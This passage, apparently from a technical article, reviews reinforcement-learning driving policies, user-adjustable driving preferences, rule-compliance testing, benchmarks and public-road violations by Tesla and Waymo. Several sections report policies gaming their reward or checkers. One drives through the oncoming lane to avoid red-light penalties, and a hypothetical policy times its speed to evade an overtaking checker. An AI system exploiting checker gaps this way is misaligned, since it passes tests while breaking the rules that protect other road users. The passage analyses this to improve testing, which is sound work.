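The Tartu policy committed red-light violations even though its training included a penalty for running red lights. The researchers inspected 110 of these violations in CARLA. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which their training allowed but CARLA counts as an offence. In the other 16%, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where the simulator had drawn no stop line, and drove through on red without a penalty. These violations occurred with the red-light coefficient at its maximum, because raising a coefficient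 does not correct an error in the rule itself.

The other two groups report better compliance. At medium traffic density, 5.8% of the cars that Alberti controlled ran at least one red light in five minutes, compared with 0.9% for the comparison policies, which read the state of the light directly. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because lights cover too few pixels in Alberti's small images. The best policy from Rowe's group complied with traffic lights in 99.8% and 98.9% of cases in the two stages of a test on real camera images, about the same as a policy trained to copy human drivers.

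There is almost no evidence on speed limits. The Tartu reward has no term for speeding. Yin and colleagues penalize speeding but do not include it in the five measures they report. Rowe's simulator caps the speed of a car under the compact policy at the limit, so the speeding penalty never applies. That limit is the highest speed the human driver reached in the recording plus a tolerance, not the posted limit. The tolerance is 5 m/s in the "careful driver" setting, so if the human reached 50 km/h, the careful driver may drive at up to 68 km/h.

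*SPACeR* (2025) objects more generally that policies trained purely on rewards can drift from human habits and become hard for people to predict. User settings make the policies even harder to predict if other drivers cannot tell which setting is active.

### How far the settings change the driving

Sisask and colleagues used data from the last tenth of training to check whether the coefficients had any effect. Cars drove close to the preferred lane position they were given, except near the right-hand edge of the range, where there was often no room.

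Cars left the road more often when the penalty for doing so had a very low coefficient. Above 0.25, which covers three quarters of the range, changing the coefficient made no difference.

Whether two cars collided depended mostly on the collision coefficient of the less careful car, and little on the other's. Cars with a coefficient below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles, although only about 19% of random pairs include such a car.

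### Four preferences and a fixed core

In the self-play systems, the inputs include the penalties for collisions and red lights, which no passenger should be able to lower. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, separate the two kinds of requirement. Users set four weights that add up to 1:

- **Speed** rewards driving close to a target speed based on the limit.
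- **Efficiency** rewards moderate throttle and gentle acceleration while keeping up speed.
- **Comfort** penalizes jerk and sudden changes in steering, throttle and speed.
- **Aggressiveness** rewards strong acceleration and fast turning.

The reward also has a fifth part, the core, whose weights users cannot change. It covers collisions, leaving the road, crossing into other lanes, following the route, speeding and standing still without a reason.

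The program keeps the five scores separate instead of adding them up immediately, so one recorded drive can train the policy for many users. For example, a stretch of driving that scores 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for comfort gets a total score of 0.74 for a user who weights speed at 0.9 and comfort at 0.1, but 0.26 for a user with the weights reversed.

The weights had the intended effect in CARLA. In a right turn, the car reached 4.1 m/s with all the weight on speed and averaged about 2 m/s with all of it on comfort. Sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s² for comfort and peaked at 4.2 m/s² for aggressiveness. A higher weight on efficiency lowered acceleration but not average speed, so the car did not save energy just by driving slowly.

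The car drove poorly, completing 57% of its route on average over ten training runs, seven routes and 540 combinations of weights. The researchers also left out traffic lights. They report collisions only as an average over all the combinations, so it is unclear whether the car crashes more with aggressive settings.

User preferences can also override the core if its fixed weights are too small. The comfort score starts at 1.2 points per step and falls with every jolt, so a car that stands still receives the full score. Only the core's 3.5-point penalty for needless idling keeps the car moving when a user prioritizes comfort. A 1-point penalty would have let that preference override the core.

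### Passing a request through a language model

Few passengers want to set four weights. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) let them speak instead. GPT-4.1-mini sorts each request into "fast", "comfort" or "stop" and asks the passenger to confirm. The system then switches between two policies, both of which also obey "stop". The policies are trained separately, so adding another driving style would require new training.

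The model sorted 32 of 33 test requests correctly. It misread the other, a request to stop, as a request for comfort. The passenger could correct this when asked to confirm, but a car at 30 km/h travels 25 metres during a three-second exchange, so an emergency stop should have a button.

Asking for speed cannot make this car break the limit, because both driving styles penalize speeding by 10 points per step and reward driving exactly at the limit with at most 3. In simulated city traffic, the fast policy averaged 4.51 m/s and the comfort policy 4.40 m/s, a difference of 2.5%. The fast policy mainly followed the vehicle ahead more closely, with a time gap of 3.0 seconds compared with 6.4 for the comfort policy. Neither policy collided in 25 drives, but a car that crashed on one drive in ten would still have a 7% chance of completing 25 drives without a collision.

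In *Towards Human-Centric Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the language model, GPT-4o-mini, picks a target lane based on the user's request and a description of the traffic. The target lane is an input to a single policy. That policy was trained with random target lanes, so it can follow whichever one the model picks, and an action filter can block or delay the lane change.

In one test, a passenger in a hurry is stuck behind a slow vehicle on a two-way road. The model commands a move to the left lane after one second, and the car is there by the third second. At 20 seconds the model commands a return, but a faster vehicle is approaching from behind. The car speeds up first and moves back at 23 seconds.

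The filter worked as intended here, but the car spent about 20 seconds in the oncoming lane. Across the two-way tests it averaged 6.8 m/s, compared with 5.1 m/s for a policy trained with ordinary PPO, and it had the highest success rate of the four methods in every type of scene. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the car did what the passenger had asked.

### Asking for a limit that training never covered

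Users will find a limit of half a litre per trip easier to understand than a weight of 0.3 on efficiency. To train a policy for such limits, the program draws a new limit $d$ for each drive, and the goal becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{d}\big[J(\pi_d)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_d) \le d \;\text{ for every } d \text{ in the range}$$

where $\pi_d$ is the policy when its input is $d$. Each limit needs its own Lagrange multiplier, for example from a small network that takes $d$ as input. With a single multiplier, violations at strict limits can cancel out against savings at loose ones. If half of the drives have a limit of 0.45 litres and half have 0.55, a policy that ignores its input and always burns 0.50 has an average excess of zero.

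Even perfect training covers only the limits in the range, and in practice only those the program drew. For all others, the promise rests on the network filling in sensible values. Suppose a policy has learned to drive ten kilometres at 22 m/s for a limit of 0.45 litres and at 30 m/s for 0.58, and that it picks speeds on a straight line through these two points. The fuel model from earlier then gives:

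| Limit requested | Speed chosen | Fuel burnt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 litres | 18.9 m/s | 0.43 litres | Over the limit |
| 0.50 litres | 25.1 m/s | 0.49 litres | Within the limit |
| 0.70 litres | 37.4 m/s | 0.81 litres | Over the limit and speeding |

The policy is slightly too careful between the two known points and fails both below and above them. No steady speed can meet the 0.40-litre limit, and the policy cannot indicate this. The 0.70-litre limit should change nothing, because the speed limit already holds the car to 30 m/s. A real network's output need not follow a straight line, so its errors outside the range are harder to predict.

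The self-play systems do not test this promise, since their inputs are weights. The closest evidence comes from Surmann's group, which trained a policy with weights drawn at random from a continuous range. The policy had probably not seen most of the 540 exact test combinations in training, but its driving still changed in the intended direction as the weights rose. This supports interpolation between training settings. It does not show how a policy behaves outside the training range, or whether it keeps a stated limit.

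A developer can also let users set limits, such as a fuel budget, without training the policy on them. The developer runs a policy with adjustable weights in simulation at many fuel weights and records the litres used at each in a table. The car then looks up the weight that matches the user's budget and rejects budgets outside the table. The table is accurate only for traffic like that in the simulation, so heavy traffic could still make a trip exceed its budget.

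### Speeds above the limit in cars on sale

At least one carmaker sells a system that lets users choose to speed. In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max" to Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise. Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than in the existing "Hurry" profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Electrek reported that within a day, people had seen cars in this mode rolling through stop signs and driving more than 15 mph (24 km/h) over the limit.

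According to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Tesla's manual at the time also described a setting that let drivers choose a percentage above the speed limit. A newer version of FSD removed the driver's control over the maximum speed. In *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, the reviewer on Larry's World found that only the slowest profile, "Sloth", stayed within the limit, while "Standard" exceeded it by enough to earn a ticket. A driver who sets 10% knows that the car will do 33 m/s where 30 is allowed, but a driver who chooses "Standard" can't tell from the name that the car will exceed the limit.

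Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for information about the mode and stated that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the system, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The OECD's incident monitor (2025) classed the mode's return as an AI hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm.

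NHTSA has not always treated speeding as the driver's responsibility. In 2023 it pressed Tesla into recalling 362,758 cars, partly because the software did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). It is hard to see why speeding should be a defect when the software causes it but the driver's responsibility when the driver selects it from a menu. The argument that the driver is responsible also fails for a car with no driver.

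### Where adjustment should stop

In Germany, 78% of the vehicles that Maierhofer's group checked kept to the speed limits, which weakens the usual argument there for allowing some speeding, that a car should keep up with the traffic around it. A stronger objection to allowing it is that a user who chooses more risk also imposes it on other people. The collision data from the Tartu system suggest that those people can do little to protect themselves, however carefully they drive.

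A sensible division lets users ask for more caution than the law requires, but never less:

| Requirement | The user can choose | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Any reasonable speed up to the limit | The limit |
| Following distance | A longer gap | The safe distance |
| Fuel | Any budget the car can meet | Not obstructing traffic |
| Comfort | Gentler everyday braking | Full braking in an emergency |
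| Red lights and right of way | Nothing | The whole rule |

The car should use more than reward weights to enforce the requirements in the fixed column. After the policy chooses an action, a filter can enforce the speed limit and the safe distance, whatever the user's setting. The car should also reject inputs outside the range covered in training.

A self-play policy needs one more precaution, because its training also taught it to drive with no penalty for collisions. A software fault that set the collision coefficient to zero would make it drive that way again. Developers can avoid this by training a second policy to copy the first policy's behavior at the careful setting, and giving it only the inputs that users are allowed to change.

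## Testing whether the policy keeps its requirements

Once the speed limit and the safe distance are out of the user's reach, the developer still has to find out whether the trained car keeps them. Suppose that 500 simulated drives on the truck scene's motorway give these results, which are invented:

| Rule | Drives in which it applied | Drives with a violation | Kept, all drives | Kept, where it applied |
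|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 460 | 20 | 96% | 96% |
| Speed limit | 500 | 30 | 94% | 94% |
| Return to the right after overtaking | 60 | 15 | 97% | 75% |

The car failed to return promptly to the right in a quarter of the 60 drives in which it overtook, even though this third rule is the one it follows best when measured over all drives. A test report therefore needs to state how often each rule applied, which is called its exposure. Otherwise, a car that never overtakes would appear to follow the third rule perfectly. The natural unit of exposure depends on the rule. For red lights it is the number of lights the car met, and for the safe distance it is the time spent behind another vehicle.

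### All the rules in the same drive

If violations of the three rules were independent, the car would keep all three in 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.97, or about 88%, of its drives. They rarely are, since a car that speeds towards a truck is also likely to get too close. The actual rate could be as high as 94%, if all the violations fall in the same 30 drives, or as low as 87%, if no drive contains more than one violation and 65 drives are affected.

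The developer should therefore calculate the joint rate from individual drives. A rate near the top of the range suggests that a few difficult scenes cause most of the violations, while one near the bottom can mean that the car keeps one rule by breaking another. The range also helps to check published results. In the Munich study, the charted joint rate for human drivers is below the minimum implied by the study's rates for the separate rules.

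### How many drives are enough

A test without violations does not prove that the true rate is zero. If a car breaks a rule in a share $p$ of its drives, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent drives is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Result | True rate could still be |
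|---|---|
| No violation in 500 drives | 0.6% |
| One violation in 500 drives | 0.9% |
| No violation in 60 overtaking manoeuvres | 4.9% |
| No violation in 30,000 drives | 0.01% |

At a violation rate of 0.6%, a car that makes two trips a day would break the rule about four times a year. Comparing two policies takes even more data. A developer needs about 2,300 drives with each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a violation rate of 1% from one of 2%.

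These figures assume independent drives. If the developer runs 20 recorded scenes 25 times each with small changes, the 500 drives may carry little more information than 20. The figures also apply to a single trained policy. Evaluating a training method requires several training runs. A developer who uses the test scenes to pick the best of ten policies needs new scenes to measure how well that policy performs.

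### Testing the policy that will drive

Violations during training should be reported separately from violations after training, because a combined count would include those committed by earlier, worse versions of the policy. Training violations harm nobody in simulation, but they matter if the car will keep learning on the road. They also show whether an action filter worked while the policy was still choosing badly.

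The finished policy may also choose its actions differently than it did in training. The policy in *DriveZero* picks its actions at random during training but always takes the most likely one in tests. This can change whether a car meets a limit on an average. In the fuel example at the start, the best policy met its 0.6-litre limit by overtaking in half of all drives. If the policy overtakes with a probability of 51% and the test version always takes the likelier option, the car overtakes every time and burns 0.7 litres. The developer has to test the version that will drive, with its filter if it has one.

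Human drivers are a useful reference if the same program scores them in the same scenes. On version 1 of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths in recorded scenes, *DriveZero* reached 95.3 points, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. These are combined scores, so they don't show whether the system obeys the law or which rules either driver broke. A rule-by-rule comparison would show this, and it can also expose a faulty checker. If a program flags a third of human drivers for tailgating, as happened with the highD recordings, someone should watch a sample of those clips before using the program to evaluate a policy.

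### Traffic that cannot react

When a policy is compared with a recorded human driver, the human has one advantage because the surrounding traffic reacted to that person. In the simplest tests on recordings, such as the Munich study's, other road users do not react to the ego vehicle.

Suppose a recorded car follows the ego vehicle at 30 m/s with a gap of 25 m. In the recording, the human driver overtook a truck, but the policy slows to 22 m/s and stays behind it. The recorded car keeps its speed and hits the ego vehicle about three seconds later, although a real driver would have braked. The opposite error is harder to notice. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the human in, that driver also slows down for the policy, even if the policy did nothing that would make a real driver slow down.

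Recorded vehicles can also appear on top of the ego vehicle, because they enter the simulation at their recorded time and position even if the ego vehicle has left its own recorded path. To prevent this during training, the *DriveZero* simulator adds a vehicle partway through only if the ego vehicle is within 5 m and 20 degrees of its own recorded position and heading, and the new vehicle would not hit anything. In a test, this rule would stop new vehicles from arriving once the ego vehicle strayed beyond those limits. The road would empty and the safe distance would become easier to keep, so the results would depend partly on how much traffic the ego vehicle met.

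Simulated drivers who react avoid these problems, but a simple driver model brakes for anything that appears ahead, so a car can cut in too closely without causing a collision. *DriveZero* attributes the small benefit of self-play on nuPlan to the benchmark's simple reacting traffic, which does not reward more natural interaction. It still uses self-play for its real cars. A developer can run each scene with both kinds of traffic and record how hard the other vehicles had to brake. Frequent hard braking behind the ego vehicle is a bad sign even without a collision.

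### What the benchmarks count

Standard benchmarks cover only some of the requirements. This table compares the headline scores of three of them, including two versions of NAVSIM:

| Benchmark | Red lights | Speeding | Wrong-way driving | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NAVSIM v1 | No | No | No | No |
| NAVSIM v2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 | Yes | No, only driving too slowly | Indirectly, through route completion | No |

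The NAVSIM version matters because v2 penalizes running a red light and v1 does not. None of the scores measures energy use, so anyone who trains a car to save fuel has to measure that separately.

Higher scores don't always reflect better compliance either. *DriveZero* raised its average nuPlan score from 93.01 to 93.57 by trying several actions in a short simulation before choosing one. It ranks the actions by its training reward. Neither that reward nor the nuPlan score accounts for red lights, so the gain is no evidence that the car stops at them.

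A combined score also doesn't show what went wrong. In CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, running a red light multiplies the score by 0.7, so a car that finishes its route but runs one light gets 70 points. A car that obeys every rule but gets stuck after 70% of the route also gets 70, even though it needs better planning and the first car needs to learn to stop at red lights.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examined about 100 papers that use CARLA. The most common measures were success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and the combined driving score. None of these shows whether a policy obeys a particular traffic law. Success and collision rates don't cover most traffic laws, and the driving score combines the violations it counts with other aspects of driving. The review lists safety guarantees among the field's persistent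 challenges.

Some of the tools for better checks already exist. Delavari and colleagues mention that CARLA now has a safety module based on RSS, the distance rules described earlier. The simulator also provides the exact position of every vehicle, so researchers can calculate following distances after each test without estimating them from images.

### Passing the check and breaking the rule

A rule-by-rule test is only as reliable as the program that checks each rule. Training favors whatever behavior earns the most reward, including behavior that exploits gaps in the checker. The policy trained on the map of Tartu exploited one such gap by driving around a stop line through the oncoming lane.

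The rule for returning to the right has a similar gap. The reward machine described earlier restarts its five-second count whenever the safe space on the right disappears. A policy could therefore block the left-hand lane without ever incurring a penalty, by adjusting the car's speed so that it draws level with another slow vehicle every four seconds.

Three precautions help:

- **Use a separate checker for the final test.** It should define the rule differently from the one used in training, for example by the share of free road on the right that the car ignored.
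- **Move the thresholds.** If compliance is 97% with a limit of five seconds and 60% with 4.5, the policy is driving right at the edge of the checker.
- **Watch some of the drives that passed.** Reviewing only the failures can never reveal a violation that the checker missed.

### Searching for joint failures

Ordinary test drives may contain few moments when several requirements fail together. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to look for such moments. The learning program controls the surrounding traffic and earns rewards when the tested car gets close to breaking its requirements. The tested car ran Interfuser, a CARLA driving system that turns camera and laser-scanner data into driving commands and corrects them with a safety controller.

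The study used five requirements:

| Requirement | Broken if |
|---|---|
| Distance | The nearest object is less than 5 m away |
| Time to collision | It is below 1 second |
| Route | The car does not complete it |
| Comfort | Jerk exceeds 0.9 m/s³ |
| Speed | It falls outside a range based on surrounding traffic |

The researchers combined these into ten pairs and tested each pair on six roads, including a motorway, a junction and a merge. Two other vehicles shared the road with the car. At each step, the program told one of those two vehicles to keep its lane, change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or brake hard. The program practised for 1,200 short episodes per setting, and the researchers then measured 100 more.

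They compared two versions of the program. One added the rewards for the two violations with equal weights. The other took the weights as an extra input and learned to pursue the rewards under many weightings, like the adjustable driving policies in the previous section.

| | Equal weights | Many weightings |
|---|---|---|
| Drives that broke both requirements | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Severity of joint violations, from 0 to 1 | 0.568 | 0.543 |
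| Drives with a collision | 43.8% | 45.2% |

In a pilot study, both versions clearly outperformed random search. Learning many weightings exposed more joint failures and a wider variety of scenes, while equal weights produced slightly more severe violations. The difference in collisions was not statistically significant. A developer who can run only one version should probably choose many weightings, because varied failures are more useful for finding faults than slightly more severe versions of the same failure.

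The averages hide large differences between pairs of objectives. When the program aimed at comfort and speed, the odds of a collision were 13 times as high with many weightings as with equal weights. When it aimed at comfort and time to collision, the odds with many weightings were half those with equal weights.

Pairs that included time to collision produced almost no joint violations. The way the study counts violations explains this better than Wu and colleagues' suggestion that Interfuser controls time to collision strictly. Cars crashed in these tests too, and just before a crash the time to collision is close to zero. The study takes the lowest value in each of up to five steps and averages these values over the episode. An episode with one step at 0.2 seconds and four at 5 seconds averages about 4 seconds, above the threshold of 1 second, so the study doesn't count the near miss as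 a violation. The same averaging applies to distance. For a requirement that must hold at every moment, the test should use the worst value in the drive.

The comfort threshold, by contrast, is too strict. A car that takes one second to build up to gentle braking of 2 m/s² has a jerk of 2 m/s³, more than twice the limit. Joint failures that involve comfort are therefore easy to produce, and many may not be worth fixing.

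A short gap and a short time to collision, given earlier as an example of redundant constraints, overlapped little in these tests. Their correlation was weakly negative (−0.24), so smaller gaps tended to go with longer times. Slow traffic could explain this, since a car stopped close behind another has a short gap but is not about to collide. A designer who drops one of the two constraints because they overlap on the motorway could make the car less safe in town.

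The program searched for scenes likely to cause collisions, so the collision rates do not estimate how often Interfuser would crash in normal traffic. The counts also include every collision, whoever caused it, and some may have been unavoidable after another vehicle swerved or braked. To identify these, a developer can replay each failure with a planner that is given the other vehicles' future movements. If the planner crashes too, the collision was probably unavoidable. The remaining scenes are useful for further training, as long as the developer reserves some for the next test.

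### Violations on public roads

Public roads are the hardest test, but records of violations there are poor. Until July 2026, police in California could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, because a citation had to go to a licensed person. In 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo robotaxi after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they could not ticket it.

Since July 1, 2026, an officer in California who sees an apparent violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a risk of injury, under the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Popular Science reports that the notices carry no fines. The DMV investigates and can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's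 permit if violations continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*.

The DMV does not appear to have published a count of these notices by early December 2026. Popular Science cites a CNN analysis of federal records and social media footage that found hundreds of cases of driverless cars running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic or ignoring road closures. These cases can't be used to calculate a violation rate, because people rarely post footage of driverless cars obeying the rules.

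*Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and 4,131 from January to July 17, 2026. The daily average rose from 11 to 21, but without the number of cars or stops, this doesn't show whether the average car parked any worse.

Total crashes can rise even as crashes per mile fall. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October. Over the same years the company put many more cars on the road, and the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles are falling. Crash counts also differ from violation counts, since the Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026.

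The most serious official action so far came on November 11, 2026, when the California DMV barred driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three robotaxis had recently driven into the same closed work area on US 101, and another had recently tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) quotes a company statement that the US 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

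These Waymo incidents are not evidence for or against the training methods described here. A robotaxi can enter a closed lane because its sensors missed the cones, its map was out of date, or its planner gave the closure too little weight. The reports do not establish which of these happened, or whether reinforcement learning played any part.

They do show what a test should include. Three cars at one closure put workers at risk three times, but they count as little more than one independent trial for estimating a failure rate, because copies of the same program tend to make the same mistake.

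Distance alone is a weak measure too. California's new regulations require 50,000 or 500,000 miles of testing, depending on the vehicle's weight, before a company can apply to put it on the road. Driving 50,000 miles with no violations would still be compatible with a true rate of one violation about every 17,000 miles, and the cars might meet very few closures in that distance.

The November incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections, and the DMV now wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. If no car entered any of about 300 varied closures that the developers had not used before, the test would show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% per closure. Repeating the closures from May would not provide this evidence, because the developers already know them.
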